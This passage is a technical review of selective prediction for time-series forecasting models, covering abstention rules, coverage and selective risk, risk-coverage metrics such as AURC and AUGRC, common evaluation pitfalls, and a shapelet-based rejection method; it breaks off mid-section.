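# Selective prediction for forecasting models: dropping the forecasts most likely to be wrong

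## Forecasting with the option to abstain

A time-series forecasting model takes a series of past measurements, such as hourly electricity demand or monthly sales, and predicts the values that come next. An ordinary model returns a forecast every time it is run, even when the recent measurements contain little useful information about the future. With selective prediction, the system issues no forecast for some inputs, and a person or a fallback method takes over. If the dropped forecasts are the bad ones, the rest are more accurate on average, but there are fewer of them.

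Since the 1950s, researchers have studied this trade-off for classification, where a model picks a label. Most of the work on numeric forecasts dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Windows, horizons and errors

Write $y_t$ for the value of a series at time $t$. The model receives the last $p$ values and returns forecasts for the next $h$ steps:

$$x_t=(y_{t-p+1},\dots,y_t)\;\longmapsto\;(\hat y_{t+1},\dots,\hat y_{t+h})$$

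The time $t$ is the forecast origin, and the $h$ future steps are the horizon. Each $\hat y$ is a point forecast, which *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes as a prediction of one statistic, the mean or the median, of the distribution of possible outcomes. An input and its horizon together form a window, and a selective forecaster keeps or drops each window. A single series yields many windows, because a tester can move the origin forward and forecast again. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) obtained 26,126 windows from 1,428 monthly series this way, and each window had twelve months of history and a six-month horizon.

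Three error measures recur: mean squared error (MSE), mean absolute error (MAE) and symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE).

$$\text{MSE}=\frac1h\sum_{k=1}^{h}(y_{t+k}-\hat y_{t+k})^2 \qquad \text{MAE}=\frac1h\sum_{k=1}^{h}|y_{t+k}-\hat y_{t+k}|$$

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100\%}{h}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{|y_{t+k}-\hat y_{t+k}|}{(|y_{t+k}|+|\hat y_{t+k}|)/2}$$

The sMAPE formula is the version from the M4 forecasting competition, as Cerqueira et al. (2025) give it in *ModelRadar*. MSE squares each error, so one large error can outweigh many small ones. MAE counts every unit of error equally. sMAPE, which runs from 0 to 200%, divides each error by the size of the forecast and the actual value, so people can use it to compare series of different scales. It penalizes forecasts that are too low more than forecasts that are too high, as *FRANS* (2022), a paper on feature extraction, notes. Against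 an actual value of 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5%. When the forecast and the actual value are both zero, the fraction is 0/0, and *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, calls for an explicit convention for that case.

The choice of error measure also determines which windows count as bad. If a model forecasts 1,050 where the outcome is 1,000, and 15 where the outcome is 10, the absolute errors are 50 and 5, but the sMAPE values are 4.9% and 40%. A rule should therefore drop the first window if it is built to lower MAE, but the second if it is built to lower sMAPE.

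### Coverage and selective risk

The selection function $g$ makes the decision: $g(x)=1$ means that the system issues the forecast, $g(x)=0$ that it drops the window. It can use the input and the forecast itself, but never the outcome, which does not exist yet. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out for classifiers the two quantities that forecasting papers now use. With $f(x)$ for the forecast, $Y$ for the outcome and $\ell$ for the error measure,

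$$\text{coverage}=\mathbb E[g(X)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb E[g(X)]}.$$

On a test set, coverage is the share of windows that get a forecast, and selective risk is the average error over those windows only. Suppose five windows have errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, for an average of 4. Dropping the forecast with the largest error reduces coverage to 0.8 and gives a selective risk of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the abstention rule becomes stricter.

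Neither number means much alone, since anyone can get a low selective risk by forecasting only the easiest windows. *Phorecaster365* applies similar reasoning to runs that produce no output. Its design tracks the missing-output rate as well as forecast error, because errors from successful runs alone can't be used to measure the quality of service planners get.

The word "coverage" also has an older meaning in forecasting. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. A model whose intervals have 90% coverage may still issue a forecast for every window, which is 100% coverage in the selective sense. From here on, coverage means the share of cases that receive a forecast.

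### Which forecasts to drop

The best possible rule depends on one quantity, the conditional risk:

$$r(x)=\mathbb E[\ell(f(x),Y)\mid X=x]$$

The expected error is the average error over all the futures that could follow the input $x$. It differs from the actual error because a forecast for a risky window can be accurate by luck. Only an oracle that knows the outcomes could drop the windows with the largest actual errors.

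Suppose first that each dropped window costs a fixed amount $\lambda$, in the same units as the error. This might be the price of having an analyst make the forecast by hand. The expected cost per window is

$$\mathbb E\big[\,g(X)\,r(X)+(1-g(X))\,\lambda\,\big].$$

The decision on one window does not affect any other, so each can be made separately. Issuing the forecast incurs an expected loss of $r(x)$ and dropping it incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so it is better to drop the forecast whenever $r(x)>\lambda$. This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked out for classifiers. If every wrong label has a loss of 1, then $r(x)$ is one minus the probability of the most likely label, and the rule is to abstain whenever that probability is below $1-\lambda$. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, extended the rule to numeric predictions under squared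 error. Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty*, used the same form of loss for forecasts over a whole horizon.

Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the cost of an error and the cost of a rejection may be in different physical units. Denis and colleagues add that a fixed $\lambda$ doesn't control how many cases the rule rejects, and the number can be very large. They therefore fix the rejection rate in advance.

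In terms of coverage, the problem becomes: keep at least a share $c$ of the windows and make the selective risk as small as possible. The answer has the same shape as before. Take any rule that keeps some windows with a high conditional risk while dropping equally common ones with a lower risk. Swapping the two groups leaves coverage unchanged and lowers the average error. No such swap is left only when every kept window has a conditional risk no higher than any dropped window. So the optimal rule is a threshold at the $c$-quantile of the conditional risk:

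$$g(x)=1 \iff r(x)\le\tau_c,\qquad \Pr\big(r(X)\le\tau_c\big)=c$$

If many windows tie at the threshold, a random draw among them brings coverage to the target. Franc and colleagues proved this for classifiers and showed that a threshold on $r(x)$ is also optimal for maximizing coverage under a cap on the selective risk. Their result holds for any given predictor, however poor. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horion Time series Forecasting* (Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues, 2026) proves the matching theorem for forecasts that a system must issue or drop whole. The optimal rule adds up the conditional risks of the $h$ steps and drops the forecast when the sum exceeds its $c$-quantile.

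Suppose five equally common kinds of input have conditional risks of 1, 2, 4, 9 and 25. With an abstention penalty of $\lambda=6$, the model abstains on the inputs with risks of 9 and 25, which gives a coverage of 0.6 and a selective risk of about 2.3. With a required coverage of 0.8 instead, it abstains only on the inputs with a risk of 25, and the selective risk is 4. Any $\lambda$ between 9 and 25 would give the same result as this coverage requirement.

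Under squared error, the conditional risk of a single step splits into two parts. Let $m(x)$ be the conditional mean of the outcome and $\sigma^2(x)$ its conditional variance. Then

$$r(x)=\sigma^2(x)+\big(f(x)-m(x)\big)^2.$$

If the forecast equals the conditional mean, the squared bias is zero and the rule is to drop the inputs for which the outcome varies most, which is how Denis and colleagues state it. But real forecasters are biased on some inputs, for example just after a series jumps to a new level. Suppose one forecast is unbiased and its outcome has variance 4, while another is 3 units too low and its outcome has variance 1. Their conditional risks are 4 and 1 + 9 = 10. Ranking by variance drops the unbiased forecast first, even though its risk is less than half that of the other.

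Denis and colleagues also derive how much worse a real system performs than the ideal one. The difference is the squared bias over the cases the real system keeps plus, for each case on the wrong side of the threshold, the distance between that case's variance and the threshold. Better selection reduces only the second term. Not all papers separate variance from bias in this way. What Feng and colleagues call the variance of the prediction error includes bias, because they average the squared errors without subtracting the mean error.

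### Early work and a first forecasting case

El-Yaniv and Wiener count Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest on abstaining. Chow assumed that the designer knows the underlying probabilities in full. El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped that assumption but studied noise-free problems, in which some classifier in the candidate set is always right. In such problems, a system that abstains whenever the candidates that fit the training data disagree will never err on the inputs it accepts. Forecasting problems are rarely noise-free, because the same recent history can lead to different futures.

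*Selective Prediction of Financial Trends with Hidden Markov Models* (Pidan and El-Yaniv, 2011), an early study with sequential data, predicted whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall the next day. A hidden Markov model assumes that the observed sequence depends on an unseen state that changes over time, such as a strong or sideways market. Predicting the index's daily direction is hard, and earlier work cited in the paper got 51.72% of days right with such models.

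Pidan and El-Yaniv compared two ways of abstaining. In the first, which followed Chow, they trained one model on sequences that preceded a rise and another on sequences that preceded a fall, and abstained when the two gave a new sequence nearly equal likelihood. In the second, they used a single model with five states. They measured how often the model was in each state and how often predictions from that state were wrong, then abstained in the worst states until they reached the allowed rejection rate. Because five states allow only coarse control of the rejection rate, they also tried rejecting at random within the next-worst state, and replacing each frequently visited state with a small hidden Markov model.

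The data covered 3,000 trading days from 1999 to 2010. The authors trained on 2,000 days, tested on the next 50, then moved forward 50 days and repeated. For every method, error fell steadily as coverage fell. The state-based methods beat the Chow-style method at all coverage levels, even though the authors had tuned the latter in hindsight. The version with refined states had the lowest error and also kept closer to the requested coverage than the plain five-state version. When the requested coverage was 50%, the refined version made predictions on 52.6% of days and the plain version on 63.3%.

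The score was the weak point because a state's error rate did not carry over well from training to test data, although how often the model visited the state did. The study describes this noise as a major bottleneck. It also covers only forecasts of direction, up or down, so it tests selective classification on a time series and leaves open how well abstaining works for numeric forecasts.

### Ambiguity and novelty

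The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a forecast. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the right relationship between input and outcome, either because the outcome varies a lot for inputs of that kind or because the model has the wrong form, such as a quadratic curve fitted to something that is not quadratic. More training data of the same sort fixes neither problem. Novelty rejection applies where the input is unlike anything in the training data, for example because a sensor is broken or conditions have drifted. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction, between regions where the label is ambiguous and regions with little or no training data.

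In principle, the conditional risk covers both ambiguity and novelty, since an unfamiliar input tends to produce a large gap between $f(x)$ and $m(x)$. But people must estimate that risk from past data, and the estimate is least reliable where past data are missing, which is a good reason to test for novelty separately. Feng and colleagues' system drops a window if it lies far from the training data, then tests the remaining windows for ambiguity. However, novelty is only a proxy for large error, since a model may forecast an unfamiliar but smooth series perfectly well.

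### Selective learning is a different idea

*Selective Learning for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) leaves some time steps out of the training loss so that the model does not fit noise. The method skips steps on which the model's errors have varied most across recent predictions of the same step. It also skips steps that look anomalous, based on a comparison of the model's current error with that of a small helper model. Both checks need the step's true value, so neither could serve as a selection function at forecast time.

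The trained model forecasts every case, so its coverage is 100%. Fu and colleagues report average MSE reductions of 37.4% for the older Informer model and 6.5% for the newer iTransformer. These gains are not comparable with those of a system that lowers its error by answering fewer cases.

### Score, threshold, decision, measurement

No one knows $r(x)$ for a real series, so a working system uses a rejection score $s(x)$ instead, which should be higher where a larger error is likely. For a fixed coverage, the score only has to put the windows in the right order. Franc and colleagues call such a score "proper". Multiplying it by ten doesn't change which windows the system rejects. In Chow's cost form, the score must also estimate the error in its actual units, because it is compared with $\lambda$.

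A threshold then turns scores into decisions. To keep 80% of windows, a designer can take the 80th percentile of the scores on earlier windows and drop any new window that scores above it. Inácio and colleagues train a second model to predict where a window's error will rank among the errors of its own series, and drop the window if the predicted rank reaches a cut-off. Once the outcomes arrive, the tester can calculate the share of windows the system actually kept and compare the average error on those windows with the average over all windows.

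## How error is measured before and after dropping

Suppose a tester runs a forecasting model on ten windows and gets errors of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 10. The average error is 3. The tester then drops two windows, which brings coverage to 0.8, and wants to know whether the remaining forecasts are better.

The average error of the remaining eight windows depends on which two are dropped. The oracle drops the 5 and the 10 and leaves an average of 15/8 = 1.875, the lowest any rule can reach at this coverage. A fair score, which is informative about error but imperfect, drops the 10 and one of the 2s and leaves 18/8 = 2.25. Random dropping removes, on average, a fifth of the error along with a fifth of the windows, so the expected result is still 3. A harmful score that drops two of the 1s leaves 28/8 = 3.5, which is worse than dropping nothing.

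In practice, the score used to choose which forecasts to drop can increase the error on those that are kept. Inácio and colleagues tested a rule that drops the windows with the widest prediction intervals, which are built from recent forecast errors. On a collection of monthly tourism series, one neural network had an average sMAPE of 0.288 when it issued every forecast. The error on the kept forecasts rose to 0.304 at a rejection setting of 20% and 0.325 at 40%. The oracle reached 0.214 and 0.172 at the same settings, so dropping different windows would have reduced the error.

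### Counting a dropped window as zero

All of these averages are selective risks, so the divisor is the number of kept windows. Some studies divide by the number of all windows instead. Tomar, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *Shapelets-Enriched Selective Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, for example, set the error of each dropped window to 0. The result is the zero-counted error, which equals coverage times selective risk. In the ten-window example, the two measures give very different impressions:

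| Rule | Errors dropped | Selective risk | Change from 3 | Zero-counted error | Change from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10, 5 | 1.875 | −37.5% | 1.5 | −50% |
| Fair score | 10, 2 | 2.25 | −25% | 1.8 | −40% |
| Random (expected) | any two | 3 | 0% | 2.4 | −20% |
| Harmful score | 1, 1 | 3.5 | +17% | 2.8 | −7% |

Every rule, even the harmful one, seems to beat the original error of 3 when measured by zero-counted error. Errors are never negative, so dropping a window can only lower the total or leave it unchanged, while the divisor stays at ten. The interval-width rule on the tourism data would also look like a success. If it kept exactly 80% of the windows, its zero-counted error would be 0.8 × 0.304 = 0.243, which is 16% below 0.288.

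The mistake is to compare the zero-counted error with the full error. The fair comparison is with coverage times the full error, here 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, since that is what random dropping would leave. Measured against 2.4, the oracle is 37.5% better, the fair score 25% better and the harmful score 17% worse. These are exactly the changes in selective risk, because both sides of the comparison now carry the same factor of 0.8. A reader can therefore correct a published figure. If a study reports that the zero-counted error fell by a fraction $d$ at coverage $c$, the selective risk fell by

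$$1-\frac{1-d}{c}.$$

At a coverage of 0.8, a reported error reduction of 40% corresponds to a fair score of 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 25%, and a reported reduction of 20% corresponds to a fair score of 0%.

### When zero is the right number

Zero-counted error makes sense if every dropped forecast goes to a person who always answers correctly. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022), a set of benchmark data for testing models under changed conditions, uses it to draw error-retention curves. These plot the average error over the whole dataset as more of the model's least certain predictions are replaced with the true answers. If the replaced predictions are chosen at random, the curve is a straight line from the full error down to zero. A useful uncertainty score has to produce a curve below that line.

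A perfect helper is more plausible for medical images, one of the tasks in *Shifts 2.0*, than for forecasts. A specialist can look at a scan again, but nobody knows next week's electricity demand. The person or fallback method that takes over a dropped window will also make errors, so assigning that window zero error is too optimistic.

The fixed cost $\lambda$ per dropped window from Chow's rule allows for this. With $c$ for coverage and $R$ for selective risk, Feng and colleagues write the total risk as

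$$\text{total risk}=c\,R+(1-c)\,\lambda.$$

The first term is the zero-counted error, so reporting it alone amounts to assuming that dropping a window carries no penalty. Suppose instead that each dropped window adds a penalty of 3, the model's average error. In the ten-window example, the total risk is then 2.1 for the oracle, 2.4 for the fair score, 3 for random dropping and 3.4 for the harmful score. Random dropping therefore gives the same total risk as dropping nothing, as it should.

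Dropping windows is worthwhile only if the penalty for using the fallback is less than the average error on those windows. The fair score drops windows with errors of 10 and 2, so the penalty must be below 6 per window. For the harmful score, it must be below 1.

Feng and colleagues conclude that their method's total risk can't exceed that of random dropping, but their derivation assumes that the method selects at least as well as random dropping. The tourism result shows that a plausible score can violate this assumption, so a study has to test it on data.

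### The whole curve

One coverage level can flatter or punish a score by chance. The risk-coverage curve shows all of them. Suppose the fair score ranks the ten windows so that their errors leave in the order 10, 2, 3, 5, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, and a window with an error of 1 stays to the end:

| Coverage | Error just dropped | Selective risk, fair score | Selective risk, oracle | Zero-counted, fair score | Zero-counted, random |
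|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | none | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.71 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
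| Average | | 1.84 | 1.60 | 1.16 | 1.65 |

The fair score's selective risk does not fall at every step. After the first drop, the average error is 2.22, so dropping a window with an error of 2 raises it to 2.25. The zero-counted column never rises, and would not rise for the harmful score either.

**AURC**, the area under the risk-coverage curve, reduces the curve to one number. Franc and colleagues describe it as the plain average of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages. This average is 1.84 for the fair score, 1.60 for the oracle and 3 for random dropping. They also interpret it as the expected quality of a system whose target coverage someone picks uniformly at random. Results at 10% coverage therefore count as much as results at 90%, although a planner who needs forecasts for most products will never operate at 10%.

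The value also depends on how a study computes the area. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, divides the area by the width of the coverage range, and states this convention so that readers can interpret its numbers. For the fair score, that calculation gives 1.82, or 1.64 without the division. Someone who compared this 1.64 with another study's 1.84 might see an 11% improvement even though the forecasts and the score are identical.

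**AUGRC**, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, averages the zero-counted error instead. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, where they call the zero-counted error "generalized risk". They argue that selective risk, the chance that a prediction is wrong given that the system has accepted it, suits a user who already has an accepted prediction. To compare methods across all thresholds, they use the zero-counted error because it gives the chance that any given case will end in an accepted wrong prediction.

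The practical difference lies in how heavily each measure weighs mistakes on the windows that look safest. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, show that AURC is a weighted average of the individual errors. If a window is the $r$-th of $n$ to be dropped, its weight is

$$w_r=\sum_{j=1}^{r}\frac{1}{n-j+1}.$$

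With ten windows, the weight grows from 0.1 for the window dropped first to 2.93 for the one kept longest. The AUGRC weight is $r/n$, which grows in equal steps from 0.1 to 1. Multiplying the fair score's ten errors by each set of weights and averaging gives 1.84 and 1.16 again.

One badly ranked window can worsen AURC much more than AUGRC. If a score ranks nine of the windows perfectly but rates the window with the error of 10 as the safest, its AURC is 3.98, a third worse than random dropping. Its AUGRC is 1.74, only 5% worse than random dropping's 1.65.

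Traub and colleagues found this effect in real image data. They compared two ways of scoring confidence on a standard set of small photographs. One had a more accurate classifier and ranked the failures better, but the other had the better AURC. Four confident failures out of 446 had produced large peaks at the low-coverage end of the curve, and the images that caused confident failures were ambiguous or mislabeled. They also compared 13 scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

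These were classification tasks, where every error is 0 or 1. Traub and colleagues expect the overweighting to get worse when errors vary in size, as they normally do in forecasting. Random dropping gives an AUGRC of about half the full error (1.65 in the ten-step average, 1.5 with very fine steps), so here a value below 3 doesn't show that a method beats random dropping. If a company has already decided to keep 80% of its forecasts, the selective risk at 80% is more informative than either area, and Traub and colleagues recommend it for that use.

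### Distance from the oracle

AURC and AUGRC are higher when the model is poor, even if the score ranks its errors well. To judge the score, a study has to compare its result with the best result possible on the same forecasts.

The simplest measure is the share of the oracle's gain that a score achieves. At a coverage of 0.8, the oracle lowers the average error from 3 to 1.875, a gain of 1.125. The fair score lowers it by 0.75, which is two thirds of that gain. Zero-counted error gives the same share if the starting point is 2.4: (2.4 − 1.8)/(2.4 − 1.5) = 2/3. Random dropping achieves none of the gain, and the harmful score's share is −44%.

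*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, applies the same idea to the whole curve:

$$\text{relative AURC}=\frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}}-\text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

This is the share of the gain that the score fails to capture. For the fair score it is 0.17, so the score captures 83% of the gain over the whole curve, but only 67% at a coverage of 0.8. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so reporting only the more favorable one misleads readers.

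**AUCO**, the area under the confidence-oracle error, is the sum of the vertical gaps between a score's risk-coverage curve and the oracle's. Scalia, Grambow and colleagues (2019) introduced it under this name in *Evaluating Scalable Uncertainty Estimation Methods for DNN-Based Molecular Property Prediction* because raw curves from different models are not comparable, since each curve depends on the model's errors as well as on the ranking. Summed over the steps in the table, the fair score's AUCO is 2.45. With a hundred coverage levels instead of ten, the sum would be roughly ten times larger, so readers need to know the number of levels to interpret it. AUCO also has the same units as the error, so if every error doubles and the ranking stays the same, AUCO doubles, while the share of the oracle's gain does not change.

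**ErrDrop**, also from Scalia and colleagues, divides the error with nothing dropped by the error at the strictest coverage level. It is 3/1 = 3 for both the fair score and the oracle, because the last window each one keeps has an error of 1. If the strictest level were 0.2, ErrDrop would be 2 for the fair score and still 3 for the oracle. ErrDrop ignores everything between the two ends of the curve, and the error at the strict end is often computed from very few windows. Scalia and colleagues therefore also count how often the curve falls or stays level as more cases are dropped, which for the fair score is six of nine steps.

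**Rank correlation** measures whether higher scores go with larger errors. Spearman's version replaces the scores and errors with their ranks and runs from −1 (exactly the wrong order) to 1 (the right order). The fair score's correlation is 0.66. Because ranks ignore size, swapping the windows with errors of 10 and 5 lowers the correlation no more than swapping any other two neighbors. But if a rule drops only one window, that swap leaves an average error of 25/9 = 2.78 instead of 2.22.

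Inácio and colleagues correlate their scores with each error's percentile within its own series. A high correlation does not guarantee that dropping forecasts by score will greatly reduce the average error over all series, because a window can be among the worst of an easy series and still have a smaller error than a typical window of a hard one.

These measures can disagree sharply. Inácio and colleagues compared two scores for the forecasting network NHITS when they moved from one collection of quarterly series to another. A score based on how much the model's recent errors had varied in size had an AUCO of 0.047 and an ErrDrop of 0.84. A score based on the variance of past errors had a worse AUCO, 0.068, but a better ErrDrop, 7.38. The first score's curve was closer to the oracle, but it ranked some bad windows as the safest of all, so its average error at the strictest level was higher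 than with no dropping. Which score is better depends on whether the user plans to keep most forecasts or only a handful.

### Volatile windows and the naive forecast

Forecast errors tend to be larger when the series is volatile, so dropping volatile windows is an easy way to reduce MSE substantially. Suppose the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 in 90% of windows and 5 in the other 10%, which are volatile. The MSE is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4. Dropping the volatile windows lowers it to 1, a reduction of 71%. The MAE falls by only 29% if the error distributions have the same shape in both groups. A rule that only measured recent volatility might achieve this, and it would do so for almost any forecasting model.

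A naive forecast scored on the same kept windows helps to tell such a gain from an improvement in skill. The usual naive forecast repeats the last observed value, or the value from the same season one cycle earlier. Return to the ten windows, with the fair score dropping the 10 and a 2, and suppose that the naive forecast has an average error of 4 overall. Two quite different situations fit these facts:

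| Average error | All ten windows | Eight kept | Two dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | 2.25 | 6 |
| Naive forecast, case A | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Naive forecast, case B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In case A, the model's error is 75% of the naive forecast's both before and after dropping, because the rule drops windows that are generally hard to forecast. Users may still want the rule because it removes some bad forecasts, but the model's advantage over the naive forecast is no larger on the remaining windows. In case B, the ratio falls from 75% to 56% because the rule drops windows on which this model in particular does badly.

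It is also useful to compare the model with the naive forecast on the dropped windows. In case B the naive forecast has the lower error on them, so the system could issue it there instead of abstaining. The average error over all ten windows would then be 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.6, compared with 3 for the model alone. In case A the same switch would raise the average to 3.4, so abstaining or asking an analyst makes more sense.

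Feng and colleagues compare their dropping rule with no dropping. Inácio and colleagues also compare theirs with random dropping and an oracle. These comparisons show whether a rule finds large errors, but not how much of the gain comes from avoiding volatile periods, because neither study scores a naive forecast on the kept windows.

### Overlapping windows

When the forecast origin moves forward one step at a time, consecutive windows overlap. With a 96-step horizon, they share 95 of their 96 target values. One storm or market shock can therefore cause large errors in dozens of windows, and a rule that detects that event will seem to have made dozens of correct decisions.

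Because the windows overlap, the average gain is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent windows, though it may still be correct. For example, 9,600 such windows contain only about 100 separate horizons. If the windows within each block of 96 had identical errors and the blocks were independent, a standard error calculated as if all 9,600 windows were independent would be too small by a factor of √96, or almost ten. The factor will usually be smaller because neighboring windows don't have identical errors, but a volatile period that outlasts a single horizon can make it larger by correlating errors across blocks.

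Methods borrowed from classification often assume that test cases are independent, but forecasts from overlapping windows are not. Traub and colleagues checked their rankings with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new test sets at random from the original and recalculates the result. They drew individual images, which is reasonable if the images are independent. Zhou and colleagues also assume independent cases when they prove how fast estimates of AURC converge. For overlapping windows, a better bootstrap draws whole series, or long blocks of time when there are only a few series.

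Inácio and colleagues resampled whole series. Their method came significantly closer to the oracle than every alternative in all settings but one, the smallest collection, which had 203 quarterly series. There, the average gap to the oracle was 0.016 for their method and 0.023 for the score based on how much recent errors had varied. This difference is proportionally large, but its p-value was 0.191, so it could easily be due to chance.

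### Equal targets, unequal coverage

A threshold that keeps 80% of earlier windows may keep a different share of new ones. Suppose two systems use the fair score and both aim to keep 80%. One keeps eight of the ten windows and has a selective risk of 2.25. The other has a stricter threshold, keeps six and has a selective risk of 1.67. In a table labelled "80% coverage", the second system's risk appears 26% lower, although both systems rank the windows in the same order.

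Such differences matter in practice. In Pidan and El-Yaniv's stock-index study, one system missed its target by much more than the other. Counting dropped windows as zero error makes the problem worse, because each extra window a system drops beyond what it should lowers its measured error further.

Several forecasting papers give their main results by the coverage requested, which may differ from the coverage realized. Brusokas, Tirupathi and Pedersen's *FiTEM*, which adds a reject option to pre-trained forecasting models, reports error reductions of up to 56.4% at a target coverage of 10% and up to 35.4% at targets of 50% and above. It uses selective risk, which averages error over only the forecasts kept, so dropped forecasts don't count as zero error. Inácio and colleagues set their thresholds on a separate set of windows and list errors by the requested rejection rate, without giving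 the share actually rejected. Methods can instead be compared at the coverage they realized, or by ranking the test windows and keeping the same share for every method. The second approach tests only the ranking, since a working system can't rank future windows in advance.

When a system can drop part of a horizon, coverage has to be counted in steps instead of windows. Stradiotti and colleagues divide the total error on accepted steps by the number of accepted steps. Averaging within each window first would instead give every window equal weight, however many steps it keeps. Suppose one window keeps six steps with a total error of 12 and another keeps a single step with an error of 0.5. The error per accepted step is 12.5/7 = 1.79, while the average of the two window averages is 1.25.

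### What a study must report

For readers to interpret a gain from dropping forecasts, a study needs to give them:

- the full error and the selective risk, or a clear statement that dropped windows count as zero;
- the realized coverage on the test data, both overall and for each series, since an 80% average can hide series that get no forecasts at all;
- the results of random dropping and of the oracle at that same coverage;
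- a naive forecast's error on the kept windows and on the dropped ones;
- the spacing of the forecast origins, with a margin of error that allows for overlapping windows;
- for any area measure, the range of coverage and the way the study calculated the area.

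## Dropping inputs that resemble past failures

Running a forecasting model on past data shows which inputs led to large errors. A rejection score can be based on whether a new input resembles those inputs. Tomar and colleagues compare new windows with short shapes that recur in failed forecasts, while Inácio and colleagues train a second model to predict where each error will rank. Both methods use only the recent history $x$, so they can drop a window before the forecasting model runs.

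A trained model normally returns the same forecast whenever it receives the same input, so the conditional risk $r(x)$ depends on the input alone, and ignoring the forecast loses no information in principle. In practice, people have to estimate that risk from a limited number of past errors, and the estimate depends heavily on which properties of the input they compare.

### From failed forecasts to shapes

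Tomar and colleagues built their method around Tiny Time Mixers, a small time-series foundation model. Such a model is trained on many datasets in advance, so it can forecast a new series with little or no further training. In their experiments, it took 512 past values as input and forecast the next 96. They used it both zero-shot, with no training on the new dataset, and fine-tuned, with only the final part of the network trained on the new data.

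They divided each dataset into training, validation and test parts. They then ran the zero-shot model on the validation part and marked a window as a failure if its MSE exceeded

$$\tau=\bar e+2s,$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean error over the validation windows and $s$ is the standard deviation. On a dataset of daily exchange rates, the mean was 0.4506 and the threshold 1.6764, so a failed window had an error at least 3.7 times the average.

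The next step is to find shapes that recur in the failed windows. In time-series research, a shapelet is a short stretch of a series that helps to tell one class of series from another, such as a particular dip in a heartbeat. There are no classes here, so Tomar and colleagues used shift-invariant dictionary learning, which looks for a small set of shapes from which all the failed windows can be approximately rebuilt. With $x_i$ for the $i$-th of $n$ failed windows and $d_k$ for the $k$-th of $K$ shapes, the objective is

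$$\min_{d,\,a,\,t}\;\;\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\|x_i-\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_{ik}\,T(d_k,t_{ik})\Big\|^2+\mu\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|a_{ik}|\qquad\text{subject to }\|d_k\|^2\le b.$$

$T(d_k,t_{ik})$ places shape $k$ at position $t_{ik}$ in the window, and $a_{ik}$ is its weight. The squared term is small when the weighted shapes add up to something close to the real window. The other term adds $\mu$ for each unit of weight, which pushes most weights to zero, so each window uses only a few shapes. Without the limit $b$ on the size of a shape, huge shapes with tiny weights could make this term negligible.

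The method is shift-invariant because each window has its own position $t_{ik}$. Spikes three hours into one window and forty hours into another can therefore count as the same shape. Tomar and colleagues chose the number of shapes, their length and $\mu$ by cross-validation within the validation data, then kept the shapes that ranked highest by weight.

They measured each test window's distance from each shape and dropped the closest 20% of windows. Finding the closest 20% requires all the test windows at once, so a live system would need a distance threshold taken from earlier data.

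One weakness is that the dictionary is learned only from failures, so it can favor a shape that is common in failed windows simply because it is common everywhere. Suppose 50 of 1,000 validation windows fail. An ordinary daily cycle appears in 40 of the failures and 760 of the 950 successes, while a sudden collapse appears in 20 failures and 20 successes. The objective favors the daily cycle because it helps rebuild more of the failures. But only 5% of the windows with a daily cycle fail (40 of 800), the same as the overall rate, whereas half of the windows with a collapse fail. The objective does not test whether a shape separates failures from successes, which a shapelet in the original sense would have to do.

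### What z-normalization discards

Before measuring the distance, Tomar and colleagues z-normalize both the window and the shape, which means that they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation:

$$z_j=\frac{x_j-\bar x}{s_x}$$

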